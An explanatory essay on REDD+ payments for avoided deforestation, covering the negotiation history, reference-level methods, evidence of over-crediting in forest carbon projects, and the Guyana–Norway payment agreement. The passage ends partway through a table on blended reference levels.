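# REDD+ payments for avoided deforestation as a model of paying for forgone activity

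## What results-based forest payments are and how countries agreed on them

REDD+ is the framework that governments in the United Nations climate talks use to organise payments to developing countries that clear less of their forest. The letters stand for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation, and the plus sign covers conserving forest carbon, managing forests sustainably and increasing forest carbon stocks. Trees store carbon, and much of it enters the air as carbon dioxide when people fell and burn them. Land-use change, chiefly deforestation, accounts for 12 to 20 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to Climate Funds Update, a tracker of public climate finance.

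Results-based forest payments pay a forest country for keeping forest from becoming pasture, soy fields or oil palm. The payer is usually a rich government or a fund that such governments finance. The payments are called results-based because the money comes after the two sides have a measured result. The forest country largely decides how to achieve that result. It may police illegal clearing, fund parks or help farmers earn a living some other way.

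No satellite can photograph clearing that never took place. The two sides therefore agree on a number to stand in for it, the reference level, which they usually derive from past deforestation. The basic formula is:

payment = price × (reference level − actual emissions)

Suppose a country's reference level is 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, its forests release 7 million, and the price is $5 a tonne. The result is a 3 million tonne reduction against the reference level, and the country receives $15 million. If its forests had released 12 million tonnes, the country would have received nothing, though in most schemes it would not have owed anything either.

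### What the formula does not capture

The payment depends only on the difference between two numbers, whatever caused it. A result is additional only if it would not have occurred without the payment. Testing that requires an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had paid. If falling beef prices would have brought the invented country down to 8 million tonnes anyway, only 1 million of its 3 million tonnes are additional, and the payer has in effect spent $15 on each of them.

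Leakage occurs when reducing deforestation in one place increases it elsewhere, for example when ranchers stop clearing forest in one country and start clearing it across the border. A reversal is the later loss of a result the payer has already bought, for example when forest that stood in the year of payment burns or a new government opens it to settlers. Measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) is the process of turning satellite images and field plot data into a figure the payer accepts.

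How much an error matters depends on what the payer receives. Under a plain results-based payment, it receives a verified report that it cannot trade. A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne avoided or removed, and its buyer may use it as an offset by counting it against its own emissions. If the tonne was never additional, a plain payment only wastes money, but an offset also raises total emissions, because the buyer emits a tonne it would otherwise have had to cut and the forest country emits no less than it would have anyway. Much of the dispute described below is about this difference.

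Schemes also differ in the area for which they count emissions. A national scheme compares the whole country's emissions with one reference level. A jurisdictional programme does the same for a country, state or province, while a project covers a single site and is often run by a company or charity. If clearing moves from one valley to the next, the national count includes both valleys, but the project's count may miss the second. Governments in the UN talks agreed on national accounting, with smaller areas as an interim measure, but projects still multiplied. Simonet, Bos and colleagues (2018), in *Forests and carbon*, counted around 350 of them in 53 countries by May 2018. About a third had sold credits on the voluntary market, where companies buy offsets without being legally required to, and those sales came to less than 5 per cent of the reductions the projects expected to achieve.

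### Kyoto's exclusion and the proposals of 2005

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries and let them meet part of their targets by paying for projects in developing countries through the Clean Development Mechanism. Negotiators disagreed bitterly over whether protecting forests should earn credits under the mechanism, and the dispute contributed to the collapse of the climate talks in The Hague in 2000 (Silva-Chávez and Petsonk 2005, *Rainforest credits*). The rules they adopted in Marrakesh a year later allowed credits for tree planting but for no other forest activity, so protecting an existing forest earned none. The rules also capped credits from planting at 1 per cent of the buying country's 1990 emissions, according to *Congo Basin Countries and the Reduced Emissions from Deforestation and Degradation (REDD)*, by the Central African forest commission,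 COMIFAC.

Schlamadinger, Brown and Murdiyarso list the objections that kept avoided deforestation out: estimates of the savings were too uncertain, the volume of credits might be very large, the carbon might not stay in the trees, and clearing might move elsewhere. COMIFAC adds the political fear behind these objections, that rich countries would buy cheap forest carbon in the South and put off cutting their own emissions.

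Brazilian and American researchers first presented an answer to most of these at a side event of the 2003 climate conference. Santilli, Moutinho and colleagues (2005), in *Tropical Deforestation and the Kyoto Protocol*, called it compensated reduction. A country would volunteer to bring national deforestation below its average over some past period, such as the 1980s. After five years, if satellite images confirmed the reduction, it could issue carbon certificates and sell them to governments or investors. The researchers estimated that emissions from deforestation in Brazil and Indonesia alone equalled four-fifths of the annual cuts that Kyoto required of industrialised countries.

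Their replies to the old objections shaped what came later. National accounting would expose any clearing that moved within a country, although they conceded that clearing could still cross borders and that only wider participation would prevent this. To guard against reversal, they proposed that a country that took the money and then cleared more would have to accept the excess as a mandatory cap in the next period. They were much less careful about additionality. They reasoned that because deforestation was rising throughout the tropics, nobody needed to prove that a sustained fall would not have happened anyway. That assumption soon proved weak. Silva-Chávez and Petsonk report that at the Montreal conference in December 2005, Brazil announced that it had already achieved major reductions, although no such scheme yet existed to pay for them.

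The idea also entered the official talks in Montreal. Papua New Guinea had asked in July for a new agenda item, and together with Costa Rica it submitted *Reducing emissions from deforestation in developing countries* (UNFCCC, 2005) to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol. Bolivia, Chile, Nicaragua, the Dominican Republic and three Central African states sent letters supporting the item. In a passage that *The Context of REDD+ in Papua New Guinea* reproduces, the two governments argued that communities and governments have little reason to prevent clearing because standing forests bring in no revenue. According to COMIFAC's summary, they proposed either a separate optional protocol under the Convention or widening the Marrakesh rules after 2012 to cover deforestation.

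Almost every delegation welcomed the initiative; Silva-Chávez and Petsonk name the United States as the only reluctant one. The conference only took note of the submission and invited governments to send in their views, which led to a workshop in Rome the following summer.

### A market or a fund

In Rome the supporters disagreed about who should pay and what the payers should get in return. Papua New Guinea spoke for the Coalition for Rainforest Nations, which it had helped to start. Its delegate said that development aid had done little to slow deforestation and that markets were probably the most sustainable source of finance, according to UNFCCC's *Report on a workshop on reducing emissions from deforestation in developing countries* (2006). Conrad and Heal (2005), the coalition's director and a Columbia University economist, had already proposed in *A solution to climate change in the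 world's rainforests* that forest credits trade on a par with other offsets, then worth about $25 a ton. They thought this price could compete with what logging companies paid local communities for timber. In exchange, they wrote, coalition countries might even accept binding caps on their emissions.

Brazil did not want the offsets or the caps. In UNFCCC's *Submission from Brazil* (2006), its government insisted that rich countries must not use forest reductions to meet their Kyoto targets, so that Brazil's reductions would add to their own cuts. Participation would be voluntary and would create no future obligations, targets or timetables. The government based this position on the Convention, under which developing countries had no emission limits and rich countries owed them finance and technology. Under the preliminary version Brazil had presented in Rome, rich countries would pay into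 a fund, and participating forest countries would share it in proportion to the reductions each had achieved.

The November submission included a small worked example of the accounting, which differs from the basic formula only in that a bad period counts against the next good one.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference emission rate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
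| Actual emission rate | 8 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Reference minus actual | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| After carrying over the shortfall | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Amount that earns payment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third period the country overshoots by one unit and receives nothing. In the fourth it saves two units and is paid for one. It never has to repay money, so the debt matters only if the country later makes further reductions and seeks payment for them.

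The Congo Basin states, which cleared little forest, objected to rewarding only countries with high deforestation for reducing it. They preferred a market in the long run but asked for an interim fund that would reward existing forest and good management. They also pressed for payments to cover degradation, the thinning of a forest through logging, as well as clearing.

### From Bali to Paris

UNFCCC's *Decision booklet REDD+* (2016) contains all the texts that followed. At Bali in December 2007, governments invited voluntary action on deforestation and forest degradation and encouraged trial activities. Under the attached guidance, results were to be verifiable and measured against historical emissions, with allowance for national circumstances. Trials in part of a country were to be a step towards national accounting and had to include checks for displaced emissions. Governments also agreed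 to negotiate further on conservation, sustainable forest management and the growth of forest carbon stocks, which are the activities the plus in REDD+ refers to. In 2008, before the remaining rules were agreed, Brazil set up the Amazon Fund, which accepts donations for past emission reductions and issues no tradable credits.

Governments agreed on the scheme's structure in Cancun in December 2010. They listed five eligible activities: reducing emissions from deforestation, reducing emissions from forest degradation, conserving forest carbon stocks, managing forests sustainably and enhancing forest carbon stocks. They asked each participating country for a national strategy, a reference level, a forest monitoring system and a system for reporting on safeguards. Countries would work in three phases, first planning and building capacity, then carrying out national policies and trial payments,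 and finally producing results that they fully measure, report and verify.

The safeguards are seven conditions that countries should promote and support. They include respect for the rights of indigenous peoples, the participation of local communities, a ban on using the scheme to convert natural forest, and action against reversals and displaced emissions. Because reversals are treated as a safeguard issue, the UN text includes "actions to address the risks of reversals" but attaches no number to them. Santilli and colleagues would have turned an increase in clearing into a binding cap, and Brazil would have deducted it from the next payment.

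A year later in Durban, governments left both options open in the dispute over markets. They agreed that finance could come from public or private sources, and that both market-based and non-market approaches "could be developed". They also defined reference levels as benchmarks in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per year, and let countries set these levels with rough data at first and improve them later.

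The Warsaw Framework of November 2013, a set of seven decisions, requires a country to have the four Cancun elements in place, a measured and verified result, and an up-to-date summary of how it has respected the safeguards before it can receive results-based payments. Two forestry experts, one from a developed and one from a developing country, assess each proposed reference level. The exchange is meant to be "facilitative, non-intrusive", and the experts may not judge the domestic policies that a country has built into its reference level. Experts then check the result for transparency, accuracy and consistency with the reference level. They do not assess at either stage whether the payment, or the prospect of one, caused the fall in emissions. A public website lists results and payments, but a listing creates no rights or obligations. The decisions do not set a price or require anyone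 to pay.

Article 5 of the Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, brought this framework into a treaty. It encourages countries to follow and support the existing REDD+ rules, including through results-based payments, but adds no new accounting. Trade between countries in emission reductions falls under Article 6, whose main rules negotiators finished only in 2024.

### The money so far

Governments have pledged $6.3 billion since 2008 to the multilateral funds that support REDD+, according to March 2026 figures from Climate Funds Update, and Norway pledged 49 per cent of that. The funds have approved $5.1 billion for specific activities, an average of less than $300 million a year. Approvals in 2025 were unusually high at $626 million, of which the Amazon Fund approved $378 million. Money has gone to 64 countries, and Brazil has received 28 per cent of the approved total. These figures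 exclude direct payments between governments and private purchases of credits.

A large share of this money went on what the funds call readiness (national strategies, monitoring systems and training) rather than on payment for results. The Green Climate Fund, the UN talks' main climate fund, has awarded about $650 million for verified reductions. Eight programmes received $497 million of that in 2019 and 2020, and the rest went to Laos, Papua New Guinea and Uganda in 2025. The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility signed 15 purchase agreements between 2018 and 2021, which added $721 million to the approved total. It releases the money only on delivery, and ten countries have so far received $235 million.

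Those two sources total nearly $890 million, or about 17 per cent of all approvals. Including the Amazon Fund would make the share much higher, but the fund is hard to classify because donors have deposited $1.5 billion in it for Brazil's past reductions, while the fund spends the money as ordinary project grants.

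## Reference levels: estimating the deforestation that would have happened

Governments and project developers set reference levels by one of four methods, and each invites its own kind of error.

### Four methods and their errors

The simplest reference level is a historical average. A country averages its annual clearing over, say, ten years, which assumes that the pressures on the forest will stay the same. If falling beef prices then reduce clearing, the country is paid for a reduction that would have happened anyway. If a new road opens up the forest, clearing may rise above the average despite officials' efforts to contain it, and the country earns nothing. The choice of years also matters, since a period that includes a land rush gives a higher reference level than one that leaves it out.

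A country that expects more clearing than in the past can adjust its average upwards. UN guidance had allowed for this since Bali, and a later draft, UNFCCC (2011), invited countries to explain how they had made any adjustment. But the adjustment depends on a forecast. If clearing stays low after the payments begin, the government can credit its own policies and a sceptic can reply that the extra clearing would never have happened, and the deforestation figures are consistent with both explanations.

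Private projects have mostly relied on model projections. The developer picks a reference area outside the project, fits a model to past clearing there and uses it to predict clearing on the project's land. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four such methods that Verra, the largest certifier of carbon credits, approved for early projects. The methods let developers use a plain average, several kinds of regression or a simulation. Three of them limited how far the reference area could differ from the project in its exposure to the causes of clearing, and the fourth did not. A developer could defend almost any of these choices on its own, but could also try several and keep the one that yielded the most credits.

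The remaining method estimates the reference level after the fact. An evaluator finds forest that receives no payments but resembled the project area before the project began, in slope, remoteness, tree cover and past clearing, and then measures what happens in both places over the same years. A fall in beef prices affects both places, so it cancels out of the comparison. The method fails if the two places differed in some way the evaluator did not measure, or if the project pushed clearing into the comparison area. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) adds that someone could degrade the comparison forest on purpose, and that a long project may outlast any forest suitable for comparison. Sellers also dislike the method because they cannot know in advance how many credits they will have.

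### Why both sides gain from a high reference level

The country in the earlier example earns $15 million for releasing 7 million tonnes against a reference level of 10 million. If its officials can get the payer to accept a level of 12 million, the credited reduction grows from 3 million to 5 million tonnes, and the country earns $25 million without protecting any more forest.

The payer can also gain from a higher reference level. Suppose the two sides settle on the higher level and a price of $4 a tonne. The country now earns $20 million, a third more than before. The payer reports 5 million tonnes to its parliament instead of 3 million, and each tonne costs a fifth less. A company that buys the tonnes as offsets gains more directly, because cheaper credits let it cover more of its own emissions. Swinfield and colleagues note that certifiers, like developers, have a financial interest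 in a larger number of credits. The extra warming harms people who have no part in the negotiation.

A reference level can end up too high without anyone lying, if several periods or models are defensible and nobody involved has a reason to argue for the one that gives the lowest estimate.

### The Amazon Fund's calculation

Brazil left itself less room for this by publishing a simple formula. According to UN-REDD's *Amazon Fund*, the fund subtracts the year's clearing from average clearing over a ten-year period, then multiplies the difference by 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare. A factor of 3.67 converts carbon to carbon dioxide, which is heavier because of its oxygen. The calculation for 2008 is as follows.

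| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Average clearing, 1996–2005 | 1.96 million hectares a year |
| Clearing in 2008 | 1.29 million hectares |
| Difference | 0.67 million hectares |
| Multiplied by 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare | 67 million tonnes of carbon |
| Multiplied by 3.67 | 246 million tonnes of carbon dioxide |
| Multiplied by $5 a tonne | $1.23 billion |

The $1.2 billion was the most the fund could raise for that year's result, and no donor was obliged to pay it. Norway's first payment, in October 2009, was $20.9 million for 4.2 million tonnes of reductions from 2006. Because the price per tonne was fixed, a higher reference level would not have given Norway more tonnes per dollar, but would only have given the fund more tonnes to set against donations.

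The carbon figure was deliberately low. Published estimates for the Amazon ranged from 130 to 320 tonnes per hectare, and even the lowest would have raised the 2008 ceiling to $1.6 billion. The deforestation average was not similarly cautious, since it included the very high clearing of 2004, when Brazil adopted its action plan against deforestation. Between 2003 and 2008 the government created 148 protected areas and jailed more than 700 people for illegal logging. Much of the fall in deforestation therefore came before the fund existed. A payment made in 2009 cannot have caused a reduction in 2006, although the hope of future payment might have helped a little.

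Every five years the fund moves the ten-year period forward. Suppose a country clears 2 million hectares a year for a decade and 1 million a year after that.

| Million hectares a year | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference level | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Actual clearing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Result that can earn payment | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

From the eleventh year the country earns nothing for holding clearing at half its old rate. That is reasonable if the lower rate has become normal, but not if keeping it low still takes policing and money every year. The average is the same in both cases. It also rewards the country for letting clearing rise again. If clearing returns to 2 million hectares a year in years 11 to 15, the reference level for the next five years rises to 1.5 million and the country can start earning again.

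The amount Brazil could claim each year was shrinking, so its officials added the unpaid years together. They calculated that results from 2006 to 2016 entitled the country to about $21 billion, or 4.2 billion tonnes at $5 a tonne. The donors have paid a small fraction of that. Norway and Germany accepted that they were rewarding past reductions, but they were more interested in recent ones because paying for those might encourage more. The $21 billion follows from the formula, and Brazil did reduce clearing, but the sum is not an estimate of what the payments achieved.

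### Checking project baselines against real forest

Most evidence on how inaccurate reference levels are comes from private projects, which call them baselines. There are many projects, and it is easier to find similar forest not covered by payments to compare them with than to find a country comparable to Brazil.

In 2020 West and other researchers examined 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. They used synthetic control, comparing each project with a weighted mix of unpaid rural landholdings whose earlier clearing had followed the same path, and concluded that the projects had overstated their effect. West and colleagues later traced much of the overstatement to developers basing their forecasts on the high clearing rates before 2004. Government action then reduced clearing across the region, both inside and outside the projects. The Amazon Fund's first reference period covers many of the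 same years, but the fund rewarded the government whose policing had reduced clearing, while the projects sold credits for that reduction.

That left open whether Brazil was a special case. The researchers' 2023 study covered 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia, countries that had not seen a national fall in deforestation comparable to Brazil's. They built comparison areas from forest under similar pressure and dropped the sites where the match was poor. Of the 26 remaining sites, six showed some evidence of less clearing than their comparison areas. Half of the Peruvian sites showed such evidence, and none of the African sites did. Even in Peru, one estimate put the average reduction at 686 hectares a year, while the projects' own baselines averaged 3,661 hectares of expected clearing.

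Eighteen of the projects had published enough data to convert this into credits. Their developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but West and colleagues found support for 5.5 million, or 6 per cent. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million to offset their own emissions, almost three times the supported amount. The researchers offered three explanations for the high baselines, which their data could not distinguish: honest misjudgement based on alarming past trends, rules that fixed a baseline for ten years whatever happened, and deliberate inflation.

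*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 52 projects in 12 countries. Some projects consist of several separate areas, so the sample had 66 units. According to the science magazine Eos, clearing fell significantly in 21 of them, by up to 99 per cent in one part of the Brazilian Amazon. In 17 per cent of the units, clearing was higher than in the comparison areas. About a third had baselines ten times as high as the researchers' estimates, and measured forest protection backed 13.2 per cent of the credits.

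### The dispute over satellite data and control areas

Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reported that Verra rejected the 2023 findings, calling the methods flawed, though it was already overhauling its own standards. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) replied in detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one belonged to a Verra advisory group.

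Their main complaint concerned the global satellite map that West and colleagues had used. Suppose a map detects a share *d* of real clearing and wrongly marks a share *f* of intact forest as cleared. If both shares are the same inside the project and in the comparison area, then

measured difference = true difference × (*d* − *f*)

so errors that look neutral always shrink the project's apparent effect. For wet tropical forest, the map's makers put *d* at 0.83 and *f* at 0.002, which hides 17 per cent of the effect. For the drier forests of southern Africa, another study gives 0.19 and 0.08, which hides 89 per cent. A project there could stop all clearing and seem to have stopped about a tenth of it.

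They also found bad matches. One Congolese project protects dense rainforest inside a logging concession, but three of its four comparison areas were savanna woodland with no concession. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filter from the procedure for choosing comparison areas, the result reversed for seven projects. They also corrected two arithmetical errors, the larger of which involved credits that developers had forecast but never issued. This raised the share of genuine credits from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent. The objections about data and matching are serious for individual projects, especially in Africa. The arithmetic matters much less, because about nine credits in ten still lack support after the critics' corrections.

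Swinfield and colleagues, who included West, tested the objection that global satellite maps miss clearing. In 36 project areas, they compared clearing on a European Union map of moist tropical forest with the figures developers had obtained from their own, locally tuned maps. If global maps missed clearing, the EU map should have shown less, but it showed more, with a median of 0.26 per cent of the forest a year against 0.17 per cent. With a narrower definition of clearing, there was no gap in either direction. This answers the general objection better than it answers the objection to West and colleagues' 2023 study, which used a different map. The EU map also leaves out the dry woodlands, where Mitchard and colleagues had their strongest case.

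The same researchers pooled six evaluations, covering 44 projects and three satellite datasets. Clearing was lower than in the comparison areas at 36 of the 44 projects, but the difference was statistically significant at only 12. In total, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (uncertainty range 5.4 to 26.5). The ratio falls to about 4 without the nine largest sellers. Three projects had claimed less than the evaluations supported.

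For 17 projects, the researchers could also look for the cause of the excess. The developers' reference areas were easier to reach and less forested than the project land. The researchers measured remoteness by travel time to the nearest healthcare, which at one Peruvian project averaged 14 hours from the reference area and more than 25 from the project itself. Using the developers' reference areas instead of matched forest accounted for 57 per cent of the excess, and the forecasting models accounted for about 78 per cent. These total more than 100 per cent because the developers' own maps recorded less clearing, which partly offset the other two effects. The split is rough because it rests on only 17 projects and one of the quantities was inferred. For most of the projects, another approved method, or a different setting of the same one, would have given a more credible figure.

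Developers may have chosen forests that were about to come under threat for reasons no global dataset records, which could justify their claims. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. Their 23 projects had claimed 3.9 times the amount the estimates supported, and the strongest factor they could measure was travel time to the nearest town. Five projects had claimed less than the estimates. A hidden factor as strong as travel time would explain the excess claims of another five, and one three times as strong would still leave six projects unexplained. The title is a little too confident, since a factor twice as strong would leave only eight of the 23 unexplained. But nobody has proposed what that factor might be, and it could not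 explain the largest gaps.

These studies are only partly independent of one another. They cover many of the same Verra projects, and the two from 2026 share several researchers. Swinfield also holds a post at a charity that promotes crediting after the event. Still, critics and evaluators now disagree mainly about how much the projects achieved, and no evaluation has come close to supporting the credits claimed.

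### Testing the methods where nothing happened

All these comparisons assume that clearing in matched forest is a good estimate of what would have happened at the project site without the project. Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with placebo projects in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*. They chose 27 areas of tropical forest that resembled real project sites but had no project, and treated each as if a project had started there in 2011. Because no project had affected these areas, a good method should predict the clearing that actually took place by 2021.

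One forecast extended each area's own past rate, a second used past clearing in similar forest across the region, and a third used forest that had been in the same condition ten years earlier. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, these scored 0.13, 0.50 and 0.51 respectively. Matched forest observed over the same decade scored 0.85.

More surprisingly, all three forecasts were too low on average, so a project that used them would have received too few credits. Forecasting from the past is unreliable, but it does not by itself inflate reference levels, at least not in a decade when clearing may have been speeding up. The inflation in real projects must have another cause, and the selective choice of reference areas and models is a good candidate.

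Comparisons with matched forest erred the other way, overstating clearing by about 0.3 percentage points a year. That is as large as the average benefit of 0.26 points that Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found in real projects. They used a different version of matching on other sites, so one cannot simply subtract the error from their result. But overstating the clearing that would have happened makes projects look more effective, so the finding that most projects slowed clearing somewhat is less secure than the evidence against their claims.

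### From projects to whole countries

Using a whole country or state as the unit removes some of these faults. Nobody can choose a convenient reference area, because the country or state is compared with its own past. Two newer crediting standards, one from Verra and one called TREES, set the reference level at a jurisdiction's average clearing over five or six years. Swinfield and colleagues consider it a real improvement that analysts with no stake in the credits now do the calculation.

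The historical average can still be a poor predictor. Swinfield and colleagues report that in jurisdictions without a programme, actual clearing has differed from such predictions by as much as 100 per cent. These errors would roughly cancel out if countries joined at random, but a government that expects clearing to fall has more reason to join than one that expects it to rise. Landowners who see a programme coming may also clear early and push up the average.

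The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which decides which credit standards receive its quality label, takes a more generous view. *Observations in relation to category assessment jurisdictional REDD+* (ICVCM, 2026) argues that laws, taxes, commodity prices and the other influences on clearing are all in principle within a jurisdiction's control, so any fall in deforestation below the historical average is the jurisdiction's doing and therefore additional. This is plausible for law enforcement but hard to accept for the world price of beef. Even where a government did cause the fall, it may have acted for reasons unrelated to the payment.

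When a country seeks payment under the UN framework, its reference level also goes to the two experts appointed under the Warsaw rules. Under UNFCCC's *Methodological guidance for activities relating to reducing emissions from deforestation* (2013), they check whether the data are transparent, complete and accurate, and whether the level agrees with the country's greenhouse gas inventory. They also examine how the country uses historical data, which definition of forest it adopts and which sources of carbon it omits, and they record whether it has included assumptions about future policy.

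The experts can ask questions and suggest corrections, but they cannot reject the country's figure. The country "may modify" it in response. Either way, the UN publishes a final report with the assessed level and, where appropriate, a list of possible improvements. The process does catch technical mistakes. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level* (2025) records that Guyana corrected its treatment of soil carbon after the experts queried it, but kept an upward adjustment equal to 196 per cent of its historical emissions. The experts asked for a justification, received one and commended the country for providing it. The payer has to decide whether the number is a believable forecast.

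## Paying countries whose forests were never under heavy threat

Guyana asks for upward adjustments because payments based on its past deforestation would earn it almost nothing. It is a high-forest, low-deforestation country, meaning it still has most of its forest and clears little of it each year. Rainforest covers about 85 per cent of the land. In the two decades before Norway began paying, Guyana lost an average of 0.022 per cent of its forest a year, according to Stabroek News' *Stricter deforestation limits set in revised Norway deal* (2011). The Norwegian Ministry of the Environment's *Guyana* estimates that about a fifth of the world's remaining tropical forest is in such countries.

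If a payer had set the reference level at Guyana's average deforestation rate for 2000 to 2009, it would have been 0.03 per cent, or about 5,550 hectares a year. At the Amazon Fund's rates of 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare and $5 a tonne, each hectare of avoided deforestation would have earned Guyana $1,835. Guyana could have earned at most $10 million a year, by clearing no forest for mines, roads or farms. Its mining royalties in 2011 came to about $100 million, according to *Assessing Performance-Based Payments for Forest Conservation*, which Birdsall and Busch wrote after visiting the country in 2014.

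A reference level well above the historical average makes the payment large enough to matter. But the payer is then rewarding the country for not clearing forest at a rate it has never reached, and past clearing provides no evidence of whether the country was about to clear that much.

### The first formula

Norway wanted to try REDD+ in a country whose forests had never been under heavy threat. Norad's *Real-Time Evaluation of Norway's International Climate and Forest Initiative* (2010) explains that Guyana was suitable because it was small and its president, Bharrat Jagdeo, had promoted such a scheme since the Bali conference. In November 2009, the two governments signed an agreement under which Norway would pay up to $250 million over five years, depending on whether Guyana kept deforestation low and made progress on forest governance, such as independent monitoring and consultation with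 indigenous communities.

The *Joint Concept Note on REDD+ cooperation between Guyana and Norway* (2009) set the reference level for deforestation at 0.45 per cent a year, halfway between an estimate of 0.3 per cent for Guyana and one of 0.6 per cent for tropical developing countries that were losing forest. In the note's example, if Guyana cleared 0.3 per cent of 15 million hectares, it would be 0.15 percentage points below the reference level. That difference would count as 22,500 hectares of avoided deforestation, or 8.26 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Guyana would receive at most $41.3 million.

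The deforestation rate in the example, 0.3 per cent, is what the governments took to be normal for Guyana, so the country would have earned $41.3 million for carrying on as before.

The estimate was also more than ten times too high. When the consultancy Pöyry measured past clearing from satellite images, it found a historical rate of about 0.02 per cent, and 0.056 per cent for the first year of the agreement. Replacing 0.3 per cent with 0.056 per cent in the example gives $108 million. The forest had been in less danger than the governments believed, which made Norway's maximum bill larger under their formula.

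Campaigners noticed that clearing had almost tripled in the first year. Forest Trends' *Writing the Rules for a New REDD Paradigm* (2011) quotes the campaign group Global Witness pointing out that clearing could "increase by 20-fold and still remain within the agreed limits". Laura Furones of Global Witness told Kaieteur News (2011) that Guyana had an incentive "to both profit from expanding forestry activities and simultaneously get paid by Norway".

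### The revision of 2011

Guyana and Norway had agreed in 2009 to add a ceiling once they had better data, and in March 2011 they revised the terms. The new reference level was 0.275 per cent, the midpoint between Guyana's deforestation rate of 0.03 per cent for 2000–2009 and an average of 0.52 per cent for developing countries, as the Government of Guyana's *Reference Level Proposal* (2015) explains. Guyana would receive the full amount only if clearing stayed at or below 0.056 per cent. Above that rate Norway would withhold a growing share, and at 0.1 per cent it would pay nothing.

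Stabroek News' *Guyana faces huge cut in Norway $$* (2013) gives the size of the cut at four points on the scale. The maximum payments below apply those cuts to about 18.5 million hectares of forest.

| Clearing rate | Payment by the basic formula | Cut | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.056% | $74 million | none | $74 million |
| 0.07% | $70 million | 25% | $52 million |
| 0.08% | $66 million | 45% | $36 million |
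| 0.09% | $63 million | 70% | $19 million |
| 0.1% | $59 million | 100% | 0 |

The scale changed the incentive much more than the lower reference level did. Under the basic formula, clearing one more hectare costs Guyana $1,835. As annual deforestation rises from 0.056 to 0.1 per cent, or by about 8,100 hectares, the maximum payment falls by $74 million, roughly $9,000 per hectare. Above 0.1 per cent, Guyana receives no payment for that year, so it has no further incentive to limit clearing.

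The ceiling was still about two and a half times the 20-year average. Furones welcomed the stricter system but called the new rate "way above the historical level". She also objected to an exemption for the Amaila Falls dam, a hydropower project that would flood or clear about 4,500 hectares. The governments argued that the dam would replace most of the country's fossil-fuelled electricity and so reduce emissions overall. Without the exemption, building the dam would probably have cost Guyana a year's payment.

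### The payment for 2012

In 2012 Guyana lost 14,655 hectares, or 0.079 per cent of its forest, and mining caused 93 per cent of the loss. The Government of Guyana's *Submission for UN REDD Info Hub* lists a reference level of 18.56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for that year and a result of 13.31 million tonnes. At $5 a tonne, the result was worth $66.5 million.

The rate of 0.079 per cent is just below the 0.08 per cent point on the scale. A straight line between the published points gives a cut of 43 per cent, which leaves about $38 million. Norway paid $35 million, according to Stabroek News' *US$35M for Guyana under Norway deal* (2014).

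A payment slightly under the maximum was in keeping with the agreement. According to the Inter-American Development Bank's summary of the 2012 version of the concept note, the two governments expected Norway to pay most but not all of what Guyana earned, and hoped that other donors would join. For the previous period, when clearing was 0.054 per cent and no cut applied, Guyana qualified for about $74 million and Norway contributed $45 million, according to a Norwegian statement reposted by Verdelab (2012). Guyana's table divides the money differently, with 6 million tonnes paid for in 2011 and 10 million in 2012, but at $5 a tonne the total is the same $80 million.

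Guyana cleared about 9,100 hectares more forest in 2012 than its own 2000–2009 average, so it had no reduction to sell by that measure. The entire reduction of 13.31 million tonnes came from blending that average with the higher deforestation rate of other countries.

By May 2015 Guyana had earned $190 million of a possible $250 million, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Norway announces new contribution of US$40 to Guyana* (2015). A final payment of 9.1 billion Guyanese dollars (roughly US$44 million) later closed the agreement, according to Guyana Chronicle's *Norway releases $9.1B final payment for Guyana*. *Guyana*, a page by Norway's climate and forest initiative (NICFI), puts the total at about 1.5 billion Norwegian kroner. Guyana could not spend all of it quickly. The $80 million for 2011 and 2012 went to the Inter-American Development Bank for the Amaila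 Falls dam, whose developer had pulled out in 2013.

### The case for paying

The two governments' main argument was about leakage. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* describes a "real risk of increased pressure on forests in currently low-deforesting countries" as other countries cut back on clearing. If Brazil and Indonesia are paid to clear less forest while Guyana is paid nothing for keeping its own, loggers, miners and ranchers have a reason to move to Guyana.

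Fairness was another reason to use a blended level. The Eliasch Review, a British government study that Guyana quotes in its 2015 proposal, favoured one because it "rewards countries with a history of responsible forest policies". A purely historical rule rewards past clearing instead. To obtain a level of 0.275 per cent under such a rule, Guyana would have had to clear about nine times as much forest throughout the reference period. A government that expected payments to begin in ten years would have had a reason to start clearing immediately.

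Blending also had an accounting justification, which Guyana takes from a 2009 proposal by the researcher Bernardo Strassburg and colleagues. Each country's reference level is a weighted average of its own past clearing rate and the average rate for all forest countries. This puts the level above past clearing for low-clearing countries and below it for high-clearing ones, while the total across all countries still equals actual past clearing. The table shows the calculation for two countries with 10 million hectares of forest each and equal weights.

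| Hectares a year | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past clearing | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
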